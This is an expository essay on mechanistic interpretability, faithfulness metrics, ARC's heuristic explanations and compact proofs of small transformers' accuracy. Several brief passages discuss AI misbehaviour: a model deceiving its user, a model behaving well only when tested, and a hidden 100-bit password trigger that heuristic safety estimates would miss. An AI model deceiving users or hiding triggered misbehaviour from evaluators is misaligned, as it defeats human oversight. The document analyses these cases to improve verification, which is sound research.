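Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network, such as overwriting a unit. Run(Lᵢ) is the full set of the network's values under that intervention. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Researchers usually test this on a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

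This is much closer to what people mean when they say a network uses a method. It specifies the algorithm, its intermediate variables and the effect of changing them. But it needs a translation that somebody has to supply.

In the two XOR networks the right translation is easy to see, but in a trained network the information about one variable is usually spread over many units. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, a reversible function that redescribes the activations in new coordinates, and swap one or more of those coordinates. The claim is then that the equation holds under some alignment map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this map need not be unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that an exact match under interventions does not by itself show where each variable is located in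 the network. A claim meant to settle this has to specify the location of each variable.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how much these criteria leave undetermined. They trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. They then followed the two main strategies that interpretability researchers use.

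The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit on its own, without the rest of the network, and measured its error:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which circuit and network agree)

They found 85 circuits with zero error, then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading counted as consistent if translating the unit's activation into 0 or 1 always gave the value that the gate would produce from the translated inputs. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

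The second strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 XOR formulas simple enough for a network of this depth. Both passed every swap test, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Each of the two hand-built XOR networks discards information that the other method needs, so neither is ambiguous in this way. In the network for method B, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give activations of 0 and 0, so that layer cannot represent "x or y", which is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. A network with more units than it needs can keep such distinctions, whether or not it uses them.

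The figure of 45,543 counts a circuit with one dispensable connection separately from the same circuit without it, so it does not represent that many deeply different theories. The search also left out every interpretation in which several units together represent one gate, so in that respect the count is too low. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest explanation, but found that simplicity did not single one out.

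Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number found rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody can run an exhaustive search like this on a language model, so it is unknown whether the problem is as bad there.

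*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes two teams that published apparently valid explanations of the same model but proposed contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who wrote the paper, argue that no list of criteria could be enough to justify an explanation, because evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. On this view, interpretability cannot have a counterpart to a proof assistant's kernel accepting a proof, and can offer only better and worse reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

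### Any algorithm, any network

Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for one network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task can be aligned with every network that performs it.

The proof relies mainly on two conditions. In every layer, the activations must determine the input, and for every possible output there must be some activations that produce it. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate values. After a swap, it can pick activations that make the network give the predicted output. The other conditions are that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and that it performs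 the task. The two XOR networks fall outside the theorem because their activations do not determine the input. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy this condition, if one ignores rounding.

They also tested how easily a computer could find such maps. One test used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the giver was the first or second person named. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible alignment map, models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted that model almost perfectly from the start of training.

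A model with random weights has no method for completing these sentences, so if a test finds one, it must have come from the alignment map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several other interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

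The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and finding one that works on new inputs is harder. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. In another task, which was to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both mismatched, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed near 50 per cent with every map they tried. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose some false matches, but not necessarily all of them.

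### Limiting the allowed mappings

The obvious reply is to allow only simple alignment maps, as most researchers already do. They use rotations, which turn the space of activations without stretching or bending it, or other linear maps. In the experiment with names, linear maps gave far more believable results. Their accuracy rose with the model's own performance and came close to 100 per cent only once training was complete.

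Besides giving sensible results, linear maps are more likely to find information that the network uses, because the next layer can easily read a variable that is stored linearly. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, which is sometimes false. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store the sequence non-linearly. A strict limit on the map's complexity would miss such a mechanism, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

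Geiger and colleagues reply that the right limit depends on what the explanation is for. Even with a very contrived mapping, a researcher can in principle work out how to control the network, and they are willing to call that implementation in a minimal sense. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, which requires a mapping that follows how the network works. Linear maps have had some success at this. This view of explanation is reasonable, but it makes the specification depend on the purpose of whoever writes it.

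Some false accounts also pass when the mapping is limited. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a deliberately absurd example, a model in which the gender of a sentence's subject appears to decide whether the verb is singular or plural.

Suppose a model outputs "are" when a number v is above zero and "is" when v is below zero. Another number, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but no later part of the model uses it. Both subjects are singular, so v is −0.5 for each. The model's states for the two subjects, written as (g, v), are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

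Suppose we turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate runs along the diagonal on which g and v rise together. In the state for "the man", we replace this coordinate with its value from "the woman". The two states differ by (2, 0), whose part along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the state for "the man", (−1, −0.5), gives (0, 0.5). Since v is now above zero, the model gives "are" the higher probability.

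The model ignores g on every ordinary input, although the swap makes it look as though the model treats a woman as plural. The diagonal coordinate combines a direction that separates the two subjects with one that controls the verb, so the swap turns a difference along the first into a change along the second. Sutter and colleagues call such a coordinate a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can find such features whenever both kinds of direction exist and the groups of inputs are separated well enough, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

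Sutter and colleagues found the gender feature in a real language model with a billion parameters. No researcher would have believed that account, but one might believe their second example. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one from the units to the tens. If a model does this too, then swapping in the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had proposed such a carry variable for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, but had failed to find it with rotations. Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, and found a feature that produced the expected changes.

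They then removed those two dimensions, the supposed carry, from the model's activations. Its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. This is strong evidence that the feature is spurious, but not proof, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. It also does not rule out a carry variable that the model stores non-linearly.

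### Fixing the question in advance

Researchers can limit the allowed mappings as part of a more detailed question, written down before anyone looks at the results. For the carry, a researcher might specify one layer of one model and allow only rotations. The claim could be that swapping a single coordinate changes the tens digit as predicted in at least 95 per cent of cases, on pairs of numbers not used to find the coordinate. It could also require that the same search fails on a copy of the model with random weights, and that removing the coordinate makes the model much worse at addition. Two people could run this test and agree on the outcome. The test is in the spirit of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which proposes testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

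Méloux and colleagues suggest that if the aim is to predict or control a network, it may not matter that several incompatible explanations work. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

The reply therefore partly succeeds, because it produces statements that people can read and a machine can check, as premise 3 requires. But each statement is narrower than the claim that made the account worth having. Passing the carry test would establish that certain swaps and removals have certain effects, but not that the model carries a one as a person does or that the account leaves out nothing important. Reporting the result that way would be the same mistake as taking the proof of Corollary 5.4 for a proof of Lech's conjecture. More work could extend the Lean code to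 the full conjecture, because mathematicians agree on what the conjecture says, whereas "this is how the model adds" has no agreed formal version to work toward.

### "Does not deceive"

Safety claims are the ones for which people would most like a guarantee. One might begin like this:

for every input x in X, not Deceives(M, x)

The logic is simple, but `Deceives` has no agreed formal definition. A first attempt might have three conditions: the model's output asserts something, the model represents it as false, and the model produces the output in order to make the user believe it.

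Each condition needs its own definition. A model that writes dialogue for a lying character in a novel produces false sentences without asserting them, so false sentences alone are not enough to meet the first condition. The third condition needs a formal account of a network's purposes.

The second condition raises the problem of mechanism again. Geiger and colleagues give three requirements for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The example of gender and verbs shows how hard it is to test whether the system uses the information, because a swap can make the model appear to use information that it ignores. If the definition of deception depends on what the model represents, a proof that the model does not deceive depends on somebody's choice of alignment maps.

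A definition of honesty could avoid the model's internals, for example by requiring that the model never give a false answer to any question on a fixed list, which a machine could check. But a model could meet that requirement and still mislead people by leaving out important facts or lying about something not on the list, and an honest model could fail it through ignorance. When Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis omitted s ≠ 1, Buzzard and Ellenberg could point out the problem because everyone already agreed on what the hypothesis was. People who disagree about whether a misleading omission counts as deception have no shared understanding of deception to appeal to.

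## Exact steps against approximate faithfulness

Suppose researchers avoided the problem of specification by agreeing on a tolerance, so that each layer of a replacement network had to stay within a fixed distance of the layer it replaces. A machine could then measure the mismatch at every layer and check that it is within the tolerance. A theorem holds if every step of its formal proof is valid, but an account of a network can be badly wrong as a whole even if every layer passes.

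### Why length does not weaken a proof

A valid rule of logic preserves truth. If the first thousand lines of a proof are true and line 1,001 follows from them by a valid rule, then line 1,001 is true, and the same reasoning applies to every later line. This argument doesn't depend on the number of lines, so it works as well for 17 million lines of Lean as for the proof that 2 + 2 = 4. A longer proof does give a kernel bug or a hardware fault more chances to cause an error, but such faults don't change whether a step is valid.

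The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 was a chain of equalities, and it works because a = b and b = c together imply a = c. Approximate equality lacks this property. If a is within 0.01 of b, and b is within 0.01 of c, then a and c can differ by 0.02, and after a hundred such steps the first and last numbers can differ by 1. An approximate account of a network is also a chain of approximate steps, because each layer works on the previous layer's output. The description of layer 7 therefore starts from the slightly wrong numbers that the description of layer 6 produces.

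Formal proofs can handle approximate quantities by including a bound on the error in the statement being proved. "π is 3.14" is false, but "π lies between 3.14 and 3.15" is exactly true. Similarly, someone could prove that an account of a network is never off by more than some amount. The proof would be as certain as any other, but the bound might be too large to be useful.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

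Most measures of faithfulness rely on ablation, and there are several ways to ablate the same part. For example, the small network that adds max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x) has unit values of 2 and 0 on the inputs 5 and 3, so its output is 2. To test whether the second unit matters here, a researcher overwrites its value and checks the output.

| Method | New value of second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
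| Zero ablation: set it to 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean ablation: set it to its average | 1.65 | 3.65 |
| Resample ablation: use its value on another input, here (3, 7) | 4 | 6 |

(The average is 1.65 if x and y are each equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9.)

Zero ablation makes the unit look irrelevant, while resampling triples the output. Neither result is a mistake. The unit is 0 because x is not smaller than y, and the network uses that information. Zero ablation preserves the information because the unit is already 0, but resampling replaces it with information about a different input.

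To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the network's performance survives. For a replacement network, a common score is the share of loss recovered. The loss measures how badly a network predicts, so lower is better:

share recovered = (loss with the part ablated − loss with the replacement) / (loss with the part ablated − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the replacement raises it to 3.3. If zero-ablating the layer raises the loss to 12, the replacement recovers 8.7 out of 9, or 97 per cent. If mean ablation raises it only to 5, the same replacement recovers 1.7 out of 2, or 85 per cent. Even with the higher score, the error can be substantial. Language-model loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next word, so a rise of 0.3 means that this probability typically fell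 by about a quarter.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. A researcher might run the network on the sentence about Mary and John, then on the same sentence with the names changed. In noising, the researcher copies an activation from the changed run into the original one to see whether the network still gives the right answer. In denoising, the researcher copies in the other direction to see whether this restores the right answer.

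Noising and denoising can give opposite results. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, so each head looks dispensable. Denoising either head restores the answer, so each looks important. If the network needs both heads, noising one loses the answer, and denoising one alone does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats these cases as OR and AND gates, includes a third in which contributions add up, and combines noising with denoising to tell the three apart.

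Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis. The researcher states which properties of the input each part of the network depends on, then replaces each part's activations with those from other inputs that share those properties. If the hypothesis is right, the network's behaviour should not change. Take the first unit of the small network, which is 2 on the input (5, 3). If the hypothesis is that the unit depends only on x − y, the researcher can swap in its activation from (9, 7), which is also 2, so the output stays at 2. If the hypothesis is that it depends only on x, the researcher can swap in its activation from (5, 0), which is 5. The output then changes from 2 to 5, so this second hypothesis is false.

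*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites Miller and colleagues, who found that existing faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the method of ablation. If two proof checkers give different results for the same proof, at least one of them has a bug or lacks support for something the proof uses. But two faithfulness scores can differ even when both are computed correctly, so a machine can compute them without settling whether the account is faithful.

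### What replacement networks leave out

*Circuit Tracing* contains some of the most detailed public measurements of how much a replacement network captures. The team at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

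| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active at each word-piece | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the team replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model at once, the modified model's top prediction for the next word-piece matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so every mismatch replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. The match would presumably be better on ordinary text, which includes easier cases.

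An average error of 11.5 per cent can do this much damage partly because errors accumulate from layer to layer. Another reason is that the transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the full replacement it receives activations that the replacement produces, which are different from anything it trained on.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement. They calculate its error at each layer and add the difference back as a fixed quantity, called an error node. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, much as accounts balance when a bookkeeper adds a line for unexplained differences. Error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where they come from.

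In one example, the model completes the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph for this sentence has a completeness score of 0.80, which gives partial credit for explaining some of the inputs to each important node. Its replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that can be traced through features back to the words of the prompt, is 0.61. The other 39 per cent starts in error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score for the same sentence was only 0.37.

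Tracing works much worse on some prompts. In one case, the model refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text, but such unusual prompts are among those that matter most for safety.

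The scores also don't cover what the method does not try to explain. In one example, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended, and answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced the answer to features that mark B as the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on the attention patterns. In principle, a graph could score 1.0 and still leave out the step a reader most wanted to understand.

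Unreadable accounts have an advantage here because they can be more complete. The full graphs are too big for people to read, so the researchers prune them, which lowers completeness. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. If only a machine had to use the graph, nobody would need to prune it. But the error nodes are there before pruning, so a longer account of this kind would still have gaps.

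A matching output does not establish a matching mechanism either. Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanism by nudging the activations in both the corrected replacement and the original, then comparing the resulting changes. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between them. The gap widened over later layers. The changes matched less well in size than in direction, and the mismatch in size was greater with larger transcoders. The graphs still had some predictive value. Over 20 prompts, the influence they predicted between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of actual ablations.

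Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, choose a subgraph size and estimate which subgraph of that size best approximates the model's full output, so faithfulness depends on the size they allow. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools that read a model's activations help to predict how it will respond when someone edits its prompt. AI agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This shows that access to a model's internals may add nothing to a prediction, although it is not direct evidence against circuit-tracing graphs, which are a different kind of tool.

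### How errors grow from layer to layer

A simple calculation shows how good descriptions of single layers can add up to a bad description of a network. Suppose that describing each layer adds an error of at most e, and that each layer multiplies any error it receives by at most g. If E_ℓ is the worst possible error after ℓ layers, then

E₀ = 0

E_ℓ = g × E_ℓ₋₁ + e

The worst case is e after one layer, e + ge after two, and e + ge + g²e after three. After L layers it is

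E_L = e(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1)) = e(g^L − 1)/(g − 1)

When g is 1, the formula divides by zero, but the sum in brackets is L, so the error is eL. This table gives the worst case for e = 0.01.

| g | 10 layers | 20 layers | 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 66 | 221,000 |

If activations are typically about 1 in size, an error limit of 66 is useless. Keeping the worst case below 0.1 over 20 layers with g = 1.5 would require an e of about 0.000015, so each layer's description would have to be more than 600 times as accurate.

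The value of g matters far more than the value of e. Because a transformer's layers only add to the residual stream, a mistake there persists unless a later layer counteracts it. That alone would put g at about 1. Later layers also respond to the mistake, which can make it larger or smaller. A single value of g is a simplification, since a layer may magnify errors in some directions and shrink them in others. Still, the widening gap that Ameisen and colleagues measured suggests that g was not well below 1 in their case.

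The worst case assumes that all the errors push the same way. If they are random and independent, many of them cancel. With g = 1, the typical error after 20 layers is 0.01 × √20, or about 0.045, instead of 0.2. Independence helps much less with g = 1.5, where the typical error is still about 30. The later layers multiply the first layer's error by more than 2,000, and the errors from the last few layers are too small to cancel it.

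The assumption that errors at different layers are independent can also fail. A transcoder that has no feature for a rare concept may fail to represent it at many layers at once, as seems to have happened with the disguised request for malware.

### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long run because of worst-case errors like these. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Most of these probably cancel out or do nothing, but proving that no hidden pattern exists is very hard. ARC compares this to the digits of π, which look random, although a proof that each digit appears a tenth of the time has seemed out of reach.

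ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, an argument that assumes unexplained parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation. ARC calls this assumption the presumption of independence. For example, nobody has pointed out a pattern in the digits of π that favours or disfavours 0, so the best estimate is that a tenth of the digits are 0s.

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, applies the idea to safety. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ random tests, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million in total.

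The answer depends on the assumption. If someone discovers that two of the conditions always occur together, the probability rises to 10⁻¹², a million times higher. If all three do, it rises to 10⁻⁶. ARC calls such conclusions defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. Unlike these conclusions, a valid proof stays valid whatever else is discovered.

### Surprise accounting

ARC also has a way of scoring heuristic explanations, which it calls surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a fair coin that lands heads gives 1 bit. The score is

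total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences the explanation has to include, the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems given those coincidences, and a lower total is better.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit gives TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. ARC works through four explanations of this result.

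| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. It takes 1 bit to specify that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, so this reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

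The third explanation compares the 15 pairs of corresponding gate inputs in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one input in each pair has a NOT gate, while in later layers either both have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 more bits. The pattern implies that the halves tend to give opposite answers, with a correlation of −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to about 0.78.

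The last explanation uses 7 more bits to add seven pairs of gates, each matching an AND in one half with an OR in the other. This makes the bottom half the negation of the top half, because "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)". Since one half or the other must be TRUE, the output is always TRUE, and no surprise remains.

Only the last explanation is also a proof. The third lowered the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, yet the fourth depends on it. ARC hopes to find explanations of networks by having a computer adjust candidate explanations in small steps that reduce total surprise. Such a search could easily stall at a point like this.

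The score has the advantage of measuring an account's length and inaccuracy in the same unit. It also gives a rule for when a list is an acceptable explanation. If a network has memorised some facts, a table of those facts is good enough unless another explanation has a lower score.

ARC has tried the approach on a small transformer for which other researchers had formally proved lower bounds on accuracy. Its heuristic explanation estimates the error terms that the proofs had to bound, and the result came much closer to the model's true accuracy.

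### What ARC achieved in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. Researchers usually estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network can do at least as well in the same time by "mechanistic" means. The explanation would be written in a formal language for the algorithm to use, and ARC expects it to be up to the size of the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. This work is the closest in current research to the unreadable account in the argument by analogy.

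ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose the best explanation of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the network gives 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, or almost 0, until someone explained the 1s. That looks perverse for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a model that might behave well only when it is being tested.

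By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems with random components, such as how often a random logical formula is true. Its main result for networks is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026), which studies MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method starts with the averages, variances and correlations of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes them, without running the network. It tracks relations among up to K units at a time and mostly ignores more complicated ones.

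In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L layers of width n, the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. When K is 3, doubling the number of layers would then multiply this bound by 8. That is much slower than the exponential growth in the worst case, but when ARC announced a public contest to improve the method, it wrote that its current methods "break down as the depth grows".

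The contest's rules show how demanding greater depth can be. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. With K = 3, the conjectured limit is 512 times as high for the first phase as for the second.

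The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Sampling with 5,695 runs gives almost no information about an event whose probability is far below 1 in 5,695. Wu and colleagues used a similar amount of computation to estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller, with a relative error below 30 per cent.

Their results also show that an estimator's accuracy depends heavily on which correlations it ignores. Different units in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, but each unit is perfectly correlated with itself, so the method needs special corrections for terms in which the same unit appears more than once. When the researchers removed these corrections, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

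All of this concerns random weights, but trained weights are far from random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, in which each step of training would be an inductive step that has yet to be worked out. In a trained network, a few complicated relations may matter a great deal, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. In June 2026 ARC published one of its researchers' personal view of the agenda, which described this part as full of "half-baked thoughts". He wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

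### What a heuristic explanation lacks

Unlike a valid proof from true axioms, a heuristic explanation does not guarantee that its conclusion is true. A person can apply the presumption of independence correctly at every step and still reach a false conclusion because of a relation that nobody has noticed.

One of ARC's own examples, from the June 2026 post, shows what a proof adds. Give each whole number the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. If +1 and −1 are equally common and the values are unrelated, the average for the numbers up to 2³⁰ should be very close to 0. The researcher noted that mathematicians had proved the first assumption, while the second had no proof but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. More exactly, the hypothesis implies that the running total of the values stays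 roughly as small as it would with coin tosses. The hypothesis has since been proved. The proof did not make the heuristic estimate more accurate, but it ruled out a hidden pattern in the primes that would make the total much larger.

Heuristic explanations also have no definite end. A formal proof is finished when the kernel accepts the last step. Confidence in a heuristic explanation depends on how thoroughly people or machines have searched for further structure, and no checker can confirm that they have searched enough. Surprise accounting helps when there is a known behaviour to explain, such as a circuit that always outputs TRUE, but a failure that has never occurred produces no surprise to account for.

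An explanation also doesn't have to be something its user can verify. In the version of the plan that ARC considers practical, one algorithm monitors the network's training and produces the explanation, and a second algorithm uses it to make estimates. The second may have to rely on some of the first one's statements without checking them. ARC accepts this because it hopes to guarantee that the whole procedure is accurate on average over the randomness of training. Such a guarantee would apply to the procedure, whereas a kernel checks each individual proof.

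If a network misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain 100-bit password, the claim that it never misbehaves is false and has no valid proof, even if nobody knows about the password. A heuristic explanation that leaves out the password could still put the chance of misbehaviour at practically zero. That would be an excellent estimate for random inputs, where the true chance is about one in 10³⁰, but someone who knew the password could trigger the misbehaviour at will.

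## What happens when a mechanistic account is turned into a proof

A proof that a network never misbehaves would rule out a secret password that makes it misbehave, because a proof has to cover every input in its statement. Nobody has proved this about a large language model. Since 2024, however, several groups have proved narrower claims about particular networks. Some of these proofs use a mechanistic account of the network, and others are about the account itself. The groups first chose a specification and a way of measuring error, so their results are a fair test of how far premise 3 holds once those choices are made.

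### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether proving something about a network takes less computation if you understand its mechanism. ARC funded the work and later tried its own heuristic explanations on the same kind of network.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Given 12, 50, 30, 20, for example, a network should output 50. The networks differ only in their random seeds. Each has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Training used less than 2.5 per cent of these, and the networks get an average of 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs right.

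The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so 50 gets about 12 times as much weight as 48. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the head. Copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one input in 8,000.

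Every theorem in the paper has the same form:

P[M(t) = the largest number in t] ≥ b

Here t is an input chosen at random, with all 16,777,216 equally likely. Each proof has two parts. A general argument shows that a calculation, applied to the weights of any network of this design, gives a number no higher than the network's accuracy. A computer then runs the calculation on one network's weights to get b. The general argument is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

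These proofs fall short of the standard that the Riemann proof met. The general argument is written in ordinary mathematical prose and is only sketched in places. It also applies to exact numbers, whereas the computer used rounded ones. Gross and colleagues expected that existing methods could bound the rounding error, but left that for later.

### How a mechanism shortens a proof

The simplest proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

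A much shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. Consider the input 12, 50, 30, 20, and simpler inputs that keep its largest and last numbers but have only one other value in the remaining places, such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all these simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. The calculation therefore has to consider only three numbers at a time, which leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations, each in its least favourable order. This "cubic proof", as they call it, takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than trying every input, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953.

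The guarantee is lower because the proof counts an input as wrong unless it shows that the network gets that input right. The networks themselves are no less accurate than before.

A proof has to use more of the mechanism to check fewer than 64³ combinations. Since the head strongly favours larger numbers, any number far below the largest should make little difference. The sub-cubic proofs therefore put all such numbers in one group and assume that the input contains the most harmful of them. If the network would still be right, the proof counts it as right for every input with numbers from that group.

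Gross and colleagues describe this as a pessimal, or worst-case, ablation. In the small network that computes the distance between 5 and 3, it would set the second unit to its most damaging possible value, which is 9 when inputs range from 0 to 9. The output would then be 11, compared with at most 6 under zero, mean or resample ablation. The unit's real effect can't be worse than that, so a proof can rely on this kind of ablation but not on the others.

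They tried 102 strategies: the exhaustive proof, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. These are averages over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases taken separately | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, crude bound on the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.000003 |

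The last guarantee is true but useless, because a network that ignored its input and always answered 63 would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

The difference between 0.702 and 0.349 comes from a general problem with combining worst cases that cannot happen together. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a total and another part subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But a proof that bounds the two parts separately can guarantee only that the total is at least −10, because it combines the first part's worst case, where y is 0, with the second's, where y is 10. A proof can avoid this by moving the variation that the parts share into one of them before taking any worst case. This doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

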